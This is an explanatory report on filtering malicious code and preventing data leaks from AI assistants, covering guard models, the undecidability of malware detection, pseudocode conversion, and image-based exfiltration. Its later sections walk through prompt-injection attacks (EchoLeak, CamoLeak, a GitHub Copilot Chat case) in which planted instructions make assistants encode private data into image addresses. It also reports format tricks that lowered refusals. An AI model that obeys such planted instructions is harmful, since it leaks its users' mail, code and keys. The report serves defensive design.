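A guard model is a language model trained to classify requests or replies as safe or unsafe. It can consider the whole reply, including the explanation around the code, whereas a static rule looks for one pattern. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of four guard models from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Their categories for replies include "Malicious Code Output", which covers eight kinds of program, including ransomware, keyloggers (which record what someone types), worms and code that steals passwords.

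To train the guard model, Li and colleagues had 74 open models write pairs of examples that look alike but differ in intent. One pair contrasts a worm that spreads across an office network with a tool that lists the devices on the network. Another contrasts a program that steals a database with a script that backs one up. The pairs are meant to stop the guard model from treating words such as "encrypt" as proof of malice.

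The trained model can either write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, or return only scores, which takes about 50 milliseconds. A live chat would need the fast mode, and the slow one suits audits and disputed cases.

On 29,972 test replies, a little under half of them harmful, the largest model reached 97.20% precision and 99.45% recall when it wrote out its reasoning. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the harmless replies. The fast version scored almost the same. The best competing guard model, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, had 87.22% recall.

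These scores are impressive, but the test excluded the hardest cases. Seven models voted on the label of each test reply, and Li and colleagues discarded any reply on which fewer than four agreed. The instructions for writing the examples also discouraged ambiguous ones. In the ransomware pair, the malicious program works through every folder, renames the files and leaves a ransom note, while the harmless one encrypts a single file and stores its key securely. A backup script that encrypts a whole folder falls between the two, and the scores don't show how the model would handle it.

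The reported results also don't show how well it recognises malicious code in particular, because they combine that category with dangerous commands and attack plans. Some of those involve no malice. The examples of dangerous replies include advice to delete log files to free up disk space, which an administrator might give a colleague. The combined category is useful for an agent that will run the command immediately, but less useful for judging what a user intends.

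Performance also fell on requests that Li and colleagues adapted from five public collections. The largest model's precision dropped to 85.76%, with recall still high at 97.58%, which implies false alarms on about a third of the harmless requests. These came from security tests and probably looked more suspicious than everyday requests. Li and colleagues did no equivalent outside test for replies, so the 2.6% is based entirely on examples they built themselves, which they acknowledge may inflate the results.

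### Cloud filters

Developers who rent models from a cloud provider can often turn on the provider's filter. The filter in Amazon's Bedrock service covers code in both requests and replies. According to AWS's *Code domain support*, it checks comments, variable and function names, quoted text and the program's logic. In one example, the filter classes a request to finish a script as sexual content because a comment describes extracting films with nudity. In another, it finds a person's name in a comment.

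Those checks examine the meaning of the words in a program. They would help a company that wants no obscenities or customer details in its code, but none of the AWS examples involves malware, and the page gives no accuracy figures. Ransomware with dull function names and no comments would contain few words that such a filter could use, so detecting it would depend on how well the filter analyses the program's logic.

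Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2025) announces a filter for malicious code in model output. It covers seven scripting languages, including Python, PowerShell and Shell, and can block or allow the code it finds. The company recommends it as protection against models with poisoned training data. This document, too, gives no accuracy figures, so buyers would have to test the filter on their own traffic.

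### Why no detector can be perfect

Better training and more rules will reduce these errors but can't remove them all. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved this for viruses in the 1980s, first in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and then in a journal article, *Computer Viruses* (1987). The argument runs as follows:

1. A virus is a program that, when run, changes other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.
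2. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. Given the text of any program, it always finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
3. The detector is itself a program, so other programs can contain it and run it.
4. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on its own text and does the opposite of the answer. If the answer is "virus", it infects nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects another program.
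5. Either answer is wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Evans reaches the same conclusion with a different proof, which explains why the conclusion extends beyond viruses. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Evans adds an infection step to the end of a harmless program. The combined program infects something only if the original part finishes, so a perfect virus detector could also determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. If the original program might itself be a virus, Evans redirects its changes to temporary copies of the files, so that only the added step can infect anything.

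The same reasoning works for almost any behaviour. By Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others don't. Such properties include whether a program ever deletes a file and whether a visitor's text can ever reach a database as a command, so no program can correctly identify every insecure program either. In a review of such results, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur add that no program can always detect behaviour that waits for a trigger. Rice's theorem does not apply to detecting code in a chosen language, such as Python, because a parser can check whether a text follows the language's grammar without determining what the code does.

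Malice is harder still to detect, because it depends on more than behaviour. Cohen observed that a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, can produce a new version of itself. It then fits his definition of a virus, so he calls it a "legitimate virus". Even a perfect detector of self-copying would flag it. Likewise, predicting everything a backup script will do would not reveal whose files it will encrypt.

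The theorems matter less for everyday filtering than they might seem to. They assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, one could in principle decide the question by running the program until it finished or repeated an earlier state, but a machine with only 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. More importantly, the theorems show only that every detector errs on some program, not that it errs often or on programs anyone would write. The misses that Lunghi and colleagues measured came from incomplete rules, and more rules could catch some of them.

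Cohen concluded that any given virus can be detected by some method, but that no method works against every virus. That conclusion has held up well, and it means a filter may do well against malware that users copy from familiar examples but badly against someone who studies the filter.

### Erring on the safe side

A detector that is sometimes wrong can still be safe if its developer makes it err in only one direction. Cohen suggested accepting false alarms, and even some misses, to catch many viruses. Evans notes that a detector can avoid all misses by flagging every program, or all false alarms by flagging none. Useful detectors lie between these extremes.

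A cautious filter can permit only programs that are simple enough to check. *STELP* allows only approved grammar, packages and functions, and limits how deeply loops can nest. On the test where CodeShield blocked 68% of the malicious samples, STELP blocked all of them and allowed 98.1% of the harmless ones. The harmless programs were probably well suited to it. The test is called InjectedHumanEval, which suggests that they came from HumanEval, a standard collection of small, self-contained Python exercises that rarely need files or a network.

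A backup script needs both, so a strict allowlist would refuse it along with the ransomware. It would also refuse most of the programs that people use to manage their computers. Such a filter is more likely to withhold programs that can do more useful things.

If the program will run on a machine the developer controls, the developer can run it in a sandbox that gives it only copies of the files. This is easier than first determining what the program is for.

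### When malicious replies are rare

False alarms are already a problem for detecting code when code is rare, and they are usually a much bigger problem for detecting malicious code, which is rarer still. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000,000 replies containing code, and 100 of them are malicious. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 malicious replies. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 harmless replies. So 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

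In general, if *p* is the share of replies that are malicious, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, the share of alarms that are right depends far more on *f* than on *r*. Perfect recall would raise that share only to 1.0% in this example. For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 11,000.

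The published detectors don't come close to that. The table applies their measured rates to the same million replies.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Malicious replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| CodeShield, as tested by STELP | 68% | 7% | 68 | 69,993 | 0.1% |
| SingGuard-NSFA, largest model | 99.45% | about 2.6% | 99 | about 26,000 | 0.4% |
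| STELP | 100% | 1.9% | 100 | 18,998 | 0.5% |

These rows are illustrations, since each rate comes from a different test or kind of sample. SingGuard-NSFA would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code, because the harmless examples in its test were designed to look malicious. But its false alarm rate would have to be several hundred times lower for even half its alarms to be right.

Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each one, the 10,089 alarms in the worked example take about 840 hours. If the assistant withholds the reply instead, 1% of the people who asked for code are refused, which some companies might accept. But the refusals won't be spread evenly, and someone who writes backup tools or teaches network security may be refused repeatedly.

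A developer can make a larger share of alarms correct by running the detector only on replies that are more likely to be malicious. Suppose a check on the requests narrows the million replies to 2,000, including 80 of the 100 malicious ones. If the detector's error rates stay the same, it now catches 72 and wrongly flags about 19, so nearly four in five alarms are correct. But 28 malicious replies get through instead of 10. The false alarm rate might also rise, because a harmless request that looks suspicious is likely to produce code that looks suspicious.

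Insecure code is common, so it presents the opposite problem. On SecEvalPlus, at least 75% of the analysers' alarms were right, mainly because most of the programs were insecure. A developer can act on such an alarm with some confidence, but can't assume that a program without one is safe.

### When to ban all code

A ban on code only requires checking whether a reply contains code, which is easier than judging what the code is for. In the worked example, a ban that found all the code would stop the 10 malicious replies that the detector missed. It would also withhold another 989,901 harmless replies, or about 99,000 for each extra malicious one, which is clearly too many for a programming assistant.

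Banning all code is sensible when hardly anyone needs it. A bank's help desk might produce a few hundred replies containing code in a year, mostly for people testing what it would do. The bank would lose almost nothing by withholding them all, and a detector of malicious code would add expense and errors for no benefit. A ban is also sensible where missing one piece of malicious code would be disastrous and the application can do its job without code, as with an assistant that only summarises documents on a hospital's network.

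Having many hostile users strengthens the case for filtering out code, but only if the code has little value to everyone else. If one reply in ten were malicious, about 91% of the alarms from the detector in the worked example would be correct, but it would still miss 10,000 malicious programs per million replies. A service with many hostile users may do better to check who its users are before giving them any code.

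## Pseudocode: describing a program instead of supplying it

When a filter finds code in a reply, it can have a language model restate the code as pseudocode, which no standard interpreter will run, and send the user the pseudocode instead of simply withholding the code.

Textbooks use pseudocode to present an algorithm without tying it to one programming language. Pseudocode has no official standard, so *Isolating Language-Coding from Problem-Solving* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to test language models, sets its own requirements. The pseudocode should be concise, independent of any language's features, and complete enough for a competent programmer to turn it into a program without ambiguity.

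A teacher wants pseudocode complete enough for a student to turn into a working program, but the developer of a security filter may want pseudocode that is too incomplete for that.

Source code must follow its language's grammar exactly, and one missing bracket can stop it from running. Pseudocode has no fixed grammar, but it keeps the loops, the conditions and the order of the steps, which a prose summary such as "this program backs up your reports" leaves out.

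Blanking out parts of the code protects much less than describing it in pseudocode, because everything outside the blanks is exact. For example, a filter that blanks out the address to which a program sends stolen passwords removes only what the user would have replaced anyway.

Whether a line is pseudocode or code depends on who or what reads it. "copy report.pdf backup.pdf" is a reasonable line of pseudocode, but it is also a complete command at the Windows command prompt.

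### How a filter converts code

Conversion starts with a code detector, and any code it misses reaches the user unchanged. A language model then restates the detected code as pseudocode, following written rules. In *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used pseudocode as an intermediate step in translating programs between languages. They instructed the model to show loops and conditions by indentation, leave out types and other language-specific features, and name common algorithms without spelling them out.

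A security filter needs further rules, because these rules would let a web address or a long constant through intact. Its developer could tell the model to replace each address or constant with a description, such as "the address of a server". The developer also has to choose a style of pseudocode that is far enough from real code. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for pseudocode in the "idiomatic style" of the original language, which a reader could turn into working code with far fewer changes.

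The choice of model matters too. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary chat models often broke the rules or just rewrote the code line by line. They instead used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before answering. They still discarded 22 of its 1,081 conversions because the logic was wrong.

Fixed rules can convert code to pseudocode without a language model, as in *Generation of Pseudo Code from the Python Source Code* (2019). This is safer in one respect, because a rule-based converter cannot follow instructions planted in the code's comments, as a language model might. But fixed rules tend to produce one line of pseudocode for each line of code, so the output keeps more of the code's detail.

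Next, software checks that the result is no longer code. A parser for each language that a consumer might accept should reject it. This check is harder for shells, which read almost any line of words as a command. Numbering the lines helps, because a shell would then look for a program called "1." and find none, but symbols that join commands could still make it run something later in the line.

The filter should also check that the description is accurate. *PseudoBridge* (2025), which uses pseudocode to improve code search, has a language model check whether the pseudocode matches the program's purpose, reproduces its loops and branches, and avoids invented steps. The server can then escape the text as it would any other text and deliver it.

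### Example: a function that copies files

This Python function copies PDF files from one folder to another and skips any that the second folder already has:

```python
import shutil
from pathlib import Path

def copy_reports(source, target):
    target = Path(target)
    target.mkdir(parents=True, exist_ok=True)
    copied = 0
    for item in Path(source).iterdir():
        if item.suffix == ".pdf" and not (target / item.name).exists():
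            shutil.copy2(item, target / item.name)
            copied += 1
    return copied
```

A converter with instructions to keep the details might produce this:

```
function copy_reports(source, target)
    create the target folder if it does not exist
    copied = 0
    for each item directly inside source
        if its name ends in ".pdf" and target has nothing of that name
            copy it to target, keeping its modification time
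            add 1 to copied
    return copied
```

With instructions to be brief, it might produce this:

```
function copy_reports(source, target)
    copy every new PDF from source to target
    return the number copied
```

| What the Python code settles | Detailed version | Brief version |
|---|---|---|
| Which library functions to call | lost | lost |
| Missing parent folders: create them too | lost | lost |
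| Files ending in ".PDF": skip them | lost | lost |
| "New" means that the target has no file of that name | kept | lost |
| Subfolders: ignore them | kept | lost |
| Modification times: preserve them | kept | lost |

A Python parser rejects both versions as a whole, but the line "copied = 0" in the detailed one is valid Python by itself. That line is harmless, but a check applied only to the whole text would also let a harmful one through.

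The detailed version is not much shorter than the code, which seems to be typical. The Python programs that Wu and colleagues converted averaged 140 tokens and the pseudocode averaged 108, a reduction of less than a quarter. An experienced programmer could write a working function from either version in a few minutes. But a programmer using the brief version might take "new" to mean "modified since yesterday", and the function would then copy different files than the original code does.

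### What conversion blocks and what survives

Converting code to pseudocode prevents it from running automatically or by accident. If LangChain's arithmetic component had received pseudocode, it would have stopped at a syntax error, but it also would have been unable to do arithmetic. A user who pastes pseudocode into a terminal out of habit will usually get an error message.

Conversion also breaks payloads that depend on exact characters or values. An attack on a software flaw may need input of an exact length or a specific memory address, and pseudocode such as "send a request that is too long" supplies neither. Conversion removes data hidden in the code's spacing or variable names, although the wording of the pseudocode can also hide data.

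Wu and colleagues describe a harmless Rust program that lost a low-level detail when DeepSeek-R1 converted it to pseudocode. The program ended a loop by subtracting 1 from 0 in a number type that cannot be negative, which made the value wrap round to the largest possible one. The pseudocode replaced this with an ordinary loop that stops when the value falls below 0. Of the models used to turn the pseudocode back into Rust, only the strongest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, handled the type correctly. Attacks on software flaws often rely on this sort of machine behaviour, so conversion to pseudocode may damage them more than it damages ordinary programs.

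Pseudocode still conveys the algorithm, even if it is a harmful one. Detailed pseudocode for ransomware would explain how to go through the folders, encrypt each file and keep the key from the owner. This reveals little about a familiar kind of malware, because the general method is already public and the working code was the valuable part. If the method of attack is new, however, the idea may be more valuable than the code.

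### Turning pseudocode back into code

In 2019, turning pseudocode back into code was hard for a machine even when the pseudocode described every line. For *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) recruited 59 online workers to describe 18,356 short C++ programs line by line, then trained a model to translate the descriptions back into code. The model got 84% to 87% of lines right, but the programs averaged 14.7 lines, and one wrong line can break a program. If each line had an independent 85% chance of being right, only about 9% of 15-line programs would be entirely correct (0.85¹⁵).

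The actual result was better than that, probably because the errors clustered in the harder programs. About 25% of the programs worked on the first attempt, and 44.7% worked with up to 100 attempts and a method for finding the line that caused an error.

General-purpose language models have made this much easier. Wu and colleagues tested ten of them on problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. The models worked either from the problem itself or from pseudocode for a solution. The average share of Python programs that passed every test at the first attempt was 38% when the models worked from the problem and 75% when they worked from pseudocode. It rose from 35% to 66% in C++ and from 28% to 46% in Rust, a stricter language with fewer examples to learn from.

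Machine-written pseudocode was also easier for models to turn back into code than pseudocode written by people. On 55 C++ programs, the models succeeded 62% of the time with DeepSeek-R1's pseudocode and 53% of the time with pseudocode by experienced programmers. A filter that uses a language model to convert code into pseudocode may therefore make it easier for other models to recover the code than if a person had written the pseudocode.

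Chen and colleagues came closest to testing what a determined user would do. They converted programs in six languages to pseudocode and had five models rebuild them in the original language. They counted a program as rebuilt if at least one of ten attempts passed the tests. This is realistic because a user can run each version to see whether it works. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the pseudocode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rebuilt 80.5% of the hard programs and its smaller 7B version rebuilt 55.7%. The 7B model rebuilt 38.7% when it worked from its own pseudocode.

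Chen and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which a model could translate a program directly into another language but failed when it used pseudocode as an intermediate step. The pseudocode was wrong in 66% of cases, lacked something essential in 27% and was ambiguous in 17%, with some cases in more than one category. One small ambiguity was a loop that ran "from 0 to length of nums", which doesn't specify whether to include the last value, and the model used the wrong interpretation.

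So mistakes hindered the rebuilding more often than missing detail did. A developer can't rely on mistakes for security, because better converters make fewer of them and mistakes also harm honest users.

*Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026) reports the newest figures. Its system uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write pseudocode for a task and then Python that follows it. On 100 tasks, the programs passed 84.6% of their tests. The system also had the original task description. A user with only the filter's output might not have that description, but a user who made the request would know roughly what the program was for.

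| Experiment | What the model worked from | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulal and colleagues | line-by-line human pseudocode | programs that worked, 1 attempt | about 25% |
| Kulal and colleagues | the same | programs that worked, up to 100 attempts | 44.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, best model, Python | DeepSeek-R1's pseudocode | programs that worked, 1 attempt | easy 93%, medium 94%, hard 79% |
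| Chen and colleagues, best model | DeepSeek-R1's pseudocode | programs that worked, up to 10 attempts | easy 96.7%, medium 90.4%, hard 80.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | pseudocode and task description | tests passed | easy 97%, medium 86%, hard 71% |

The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these, so they would probably do better. But the programs were short, and most were puzzles. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for everyday software, which uses files, networks and other people's libraries.

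None of these experiments tested conversion as a security measure. The converters were trying to preserve the program, and nobody told them to leave out anything dangerous. A direct test would compare how many harmful programs people could rebuild from the filter's descriptions with how many they could write after a plain refusal. It would also have to measure how much the descriptions helped honest users.

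### What conversion achieves if a model can reverse it

The ability to turn pseudocode back into working code hardly matters when the attacker is an outsider using prompt injection. The outsider needs the victim's browser or server to run the payload, and neither will use a language model to rebuild a program from its description, though an AI agent might.

A user who wants malware can't get it by asking the same chatbot to turn the pseudocode into Python, because the filter converts the new code too. The user would have to take the pseudocode to a second model with no such filter, and anyone who has one could have asked it for the malware in the first place. Converting code to pseudocode might therefore seem not to weaken security.

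Wu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that runs on an ordinary gaming computer, solved 1% of the hard Python problems when it worked from the problem and 47% when it had pseudocode. A user with a weak unfiltered model and access to a strong filtered one could therefore have the strong model work out the method and the weak one write the code. If the strong model refused to help, the user would have only the weak model, which solved 1% of the problems without pseudocode.

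A brief description reveals less of the method than a detailed one, but it also teaches less, and with enough detail removed it becomes close to a refusal. Detailed pseudocode seems reasonable where the main worry is accidental execution, as with a programming tutor whose students paste its answers into terminals. It probably reveals too much if the program would be dangerous in the user's own hands.

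Having to convert pseudocode into working code puts some people off. Someone who wanted a script to use immediately has to find another model and test what it produces, and the second provider may refuse. None of these studies measured how many people would give up.

### Asking the model for pseudocode directly

Telling the assistant to answer all programming questions in pseudocode could backfire, though it might save the developer a step. In *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) gave four open models about 7,745 harmful questions, a collection they call TechHazardQA, and asked for answers in prose or in pseudocode. GPT-4 judged the answers and agreed with human judges in 97.5% of the cases checked.

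On cybersecurity questions, Meta's Llama-2-13b gave harmful answers 14.2% of the time in prose and 61.6% of the time in pseudocode. The rate for the smaller Llama-2-7b rose from 40.5% in prose to 91.7% in pseudocode. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B gave harmful answers less often in pseudocode (76.4%) than in prose (89.0%), and its rate was lower in pseudocode on every other topic too.

Format may not explain all of this, because the prompts differed in other ways. The prose prompt asked only for the answer. The "pseudocode" prompt told the model to write a function that performed the harmful task and listed five steps for doing so, from defining the function to testing it. That is a request for a program, and it gives the model less room to discuss or object to the question.

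Some of the pseudocode was also useless. In one printed example, a model refused in prose to explain how to manipulate genetic material during cloning, but wrote a function that "mutates" DNA by adding 0.05 to it. A judge may reasonably call the attempt unethical, but nobody could do harm with the function.

These models date from 2023, and newer ones may not have the same weakness. It is still safer to let the model respond normally, so it can refuse as usual, and to convert any code afterwards.

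### When the reader is an agent

Pseudocode is safe to deliver because no standard interpreter will run it, but a language model can. In *Language Models as Compilers*, Chae, Kim and colleagues had models work through problems by simulating the execution of pseudocode step by step. An agent with a terminal can also write the real program and run it.

In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how 19 coding agents respond to requests for risky operations, such as deleting a system file. They wrote each operation in Python and, where possible, in Bash, a Unix shell language. They also described it in English, once as a short summary and once as a longer step-by-step description. This produced 4,050 requests. The agents worked in isolated containers, and scripts then checked the results, such as whether the file had been deleted.

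The agents refused less often and did the damage more often when the operation was described in English than when it was given as code. The long descriptions succeeded more often than the short summaries. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agents did not recognise the danger in plain language, and that the clear steps helped them write a working program.

Those long descriptions name the modules to import and the functions to define, so they closely resemble detailed pseudocode. If a filter converts a dangerous script into pseudocode before passing the reply to another agent, it may remove the signs that would have made the agent refuse. The filter would report success because the text no longer parses, even though it had made the harm more likely.

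Code is not always the safer format. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues asked for malware by supplying the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do. GPT-4o refused 19.4% of these requests, while Claude Opus refused 98.9%. Most of the models complied far more readily than they had with plain-English requests for malware in earlier tests. Safety training seems to cover some formats better than others, and the gaps when a model is asked to write a program differ from those when it is asked to run one.

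Prose is executable for an agent that can write and run code, under the definition that depends on the text's consumer. No parser can check for this kind of code, because any clear English instruction would count. The agent also fills in details that the conversion left out. Given the brief version of the file-copying function and access to the folders, it would decide what "new" meant and copy the files. When a reply goes to an agent, limiting which files and commands the agent can use makes more sense than rewording the reply.

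### Limiting detail by training: safe completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to hold back detail without needing a filter. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the model learns to judge the safety of its own answer instead of only deciding whether to refuse the request. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

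During training, a reward model gives each answer a score for helpfulness, *h*, and one for safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *hs*

Suppose a full answer to a borderline question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while a general answer scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.45 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer. A clearly dangerous answer has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

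In one example, a user asks for the electrical figures needed to set off a firework composition remotely. OpenAI's older model o3 supplied them. GPT-5 declined but offered, among other things, a "symbolic, no numbers" circuit template that the user could complete from the manufacturer's data. Such a template is much like pseudocode with the constants removed.

OpenAI compared two models, similar except that one had the new training, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with the new training gave safer answers to requests that could have a good or a bad purpose, and it did about as well as the other on openly malicious ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious variant, in which the model still refuses the same requests but explains why and suggests something constructive.

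Training has some advantages over conversion, because the model can take the request into account and leave out dangerous details in chemistry as well as in code. But training produces a tendency, which a clever prompt or a backdoor may overcome. A converter works on whatever the model writes, even if the model is compromised, and a parser can confirm that the result is no longer Python.

A developer could use both and apply OpenAI's policy to decide how much detail a converter should keep. The policy's test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, and step-by-step guidance counts against a response. Detailed pseudocode for ransomware would probably fail that test, while a two-sentence account of how ransomware works would pass.

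## Images loaded from the web: when displaying a reply leaks data

A filter that turns code into pseudocode will pass a reply that contains no code. Such a reply can still leak data as soon as it is displayed if it includes an image loaded from someone else's server.

Active content is output that causes a network request as soon as a program displays it. The usual example in a chatbot's reply is a linked image, which contains the picture's address but not its data. The image is active in a chat window that renders Markdown, which fetches the picture, but not in a plain-text viewer, which shows only the address.

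### How fetching a picture sends data

An image's address contains the name of a server, followed by text that usually identifies a file. Loading the image sends that text, including any private data in it, to whoever runs the server, just as when a tool fetches a web page. Servers routinely log these requests.

In the email example, the stranger could write a message that tells the assistant to end its answer with an image from the stranger's server, using the budget total as the file name. The browser would then send the total to that server when it loaded the image.

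The image request delivers the data before the server responds, so the server doesn't need to have an image with that name. It can return a single transparent pixel, which keeps the answer looking normal. If it returns nothing, the user may see a broken image, but these are common enough on the web that few people would suspect a theft.

Browsers load images automatically as part of the page, so data can leak without the user clicking anything. Automatic loading is mostly harmless on an ordinary website, where the owner chose the images, but in a chat window a stranger can choose them through prompt injection.

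*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions for this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An email assistant can't do its job without the first two, so its developer has the most to gain from blocking the third. Many developers overlooked this way of sending data out at first. Rehberger lists eleven products he found leaking data through images, including Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard.

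### Generated images and clickable links

An image the model generates doesn't leak data this way, because the provider's own computers make and deliver the file, and displaying it need not contact an outside server. Someone could hide data in the image itself, which the next section covers, but that data goes no further than the user's screen until someone shares the file.

A clickable link leaks data only if the user clicks it (Microsoft, 2025). This makes links less useful to an attacker than images, but people do click links in answers, and checking the address first may not protect them. Rehberger describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which the assistant used invisible characters to put data from the user's mailbox into a link.

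Apps such as Slack and Teams can fetch a link to show a preview even if nobody clicks it, so a developer who permits links has to know where people will read them.

### Blocking unknown domains: GitHub Copilot Chat, 2024

The least strict defence is to load images only from trusted domains (registered names such as github.com). Microsoft would call this defence deterministic, meaning that it guarantees a particular attack will fail whatever the model writes. A classifier that looks for suspicious instructions is probabilistic, because it only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

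In 2024, Rehberger tested GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code, in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code. His post *GitHub Copilot Chat*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he put instructions in a source file and asked Copilot about the file. Copilot copied information from earlier in the conversation into an image's address, and VS Code requested the image. Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 February, and GitHub confirmed a fix on 12 June.

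Accounts of the fix differ. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, writes that GitHub disabled images from untrusted domains, while Rehberger thought that Copilot had stopped displaying Markdown images altogether. An attacker's image would fail to load in either case, so an outsider would have to test an image from a trusted domain to tell who was right. Vulners' *Source Code and data exfiltration via Github Copilot* fits Willison's account, as it describes a fix that allowed images from trusted domains and added a warning about links, but this summary is undated and may concern a different report.

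A domain check protects only the apps that include it. OpenAI added a check on image addresses to ChatGPT in 2023, but Rehberger found that the mobile apps still leaked data. The macOS app, released in 2024, also lacked the check.

The check itself can also be faulty, and so can the list it uses. VS Code has a tool that fetches web pages and asks the user to confirm any site not on a trusted list. According to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, the tool compared addresses with the list incorrectly, which could let data leak. Willison points out that the default list for the browser in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can set up a page to record incoming requests, so an attacker could have used that site to collect data. Both tools fetched pages rather than displaying images, but an image allowlist can go wrong in the same ways.

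### Link redaction and a content security policy: EchoLeak, 2025

By early 2025, one of Microsoft 365 Copilot's two defences against this kind of leak was link redaction. Before the user saw a reply, software removed any links and images in it that had outside addresses.

The other was a content security policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with a page. The rules list the domains the page may load images, scripts and other material from, and the browser blocks any from elsewhere. Microsoft's image rules had about 30 entries, some of which covered every site under a domain such as sharepoint.com.

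A content security policy can block images that redaction misses. Redaction searches the text of the reply, so it has to recognise an address in whatever form the model wrote it. The browser applies the policy later, just before it requests the image, so it doesn't matter how the model wrote the address.

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, got past both defences with an attack it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the attack began with an email from outside the victim's company. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections because it addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The victim had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, but didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

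The attack could expose the conversation and anything Copilot had retrieved or been given for it, such as emails, Teams chats, and files from OneDrive and SharePoint.

Redaction failed because Markdown has more than one way to write a link. The filter recognised the common form, in which the address directly follows the link's text, but missed a form that puts the address on a separate line, like a footnote. Copilot's chat window rendered both, so the image got past the filter and still loaded. A filter on the text has to recognise every form that the chat window renders. It would be safer to check the reply after the chat window has converted it to HTML, because by then every form has become the same kind of image element.

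The content security policy then blocked the browser from contacting the researchers' server, so the researchers looked for a permitted domain that would contact it for them. They first found a SharePoint address that fetched outside material, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams address worked without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and a Teams server forwarded the request with the data still in it. A content security policy controls only the browser's requests, so it could not block the request from the Teams server.

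Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. They add that Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common form of link from outside content. This is sensible, but it can't stop a model from writing a new image address when an email asks for one in plain English.

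Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft was in a good position to check, since the stolen data would have passed through its Teams servers.

### Routing images through a trusted proxy: CamoLeak, 2025

A proxy is a server that fetches things on someone else's behalf. An ordinary image proxy hides the user's IP address from the outside site, but it does not protect data in the image's URL, because it has to send that URL to the site to get the image.

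When someone posts a page that includes an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with one that points to Camo, its image proxy. The new address contains a signature, a code calculated from the original address and a secret key, and Camo fetches the image only if the signature is valid. GitHub's content security policy also blocked images from domains GitHub didn't own, so Copilot Chat could show outside images only through Camo.

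A model that follows a stranger's instructions can still write private data into an image address, but it can't sign the new address because it doesn't have the key. Reddy and Gujral expected a signed proxy to stop a leak like EchoLeak, but they ran no experiments.

Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, found a way around the signatures in June 2025. The company's *CamoLeak* explains that anyone can get GitHub to sign an image address in advance. Mayraz obtained signed addresses for a set of images, one for each letter and symbol. He then hid instructions in the description of a proposed code change, using a GitHub feature that conceals comments from readers but not from Copilot. When another user asked Copilot about the change, Copilot displayed the images in an order that spelled out private text.

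All the signatures were genuine. Copilot's choice of images, rather than any single address, carried the data. A later section calculates how much data such a choice can carry. The user saw nothing unusual because each image was a single transparent pixel.

Copilot has the same access as the person using it, so the attack could reach source code in that person's private projects. Mayraz extracted the description of an undisclosed security flaw from one private project. He also had Copilot search a user's code for the keys to an Amazon cloud account and send out what it found. Legit Security gives the vulnerability a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

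Camo might have prevented this if it had downloaded each picture once, when GitHub signed the address, and served that copy from then on. Mayraz's server would then have received no request when a victim's chat displayed the picture. But pictures meant to change, such as badges that show whether a project's latest version passes its tests, would soon be out of date.

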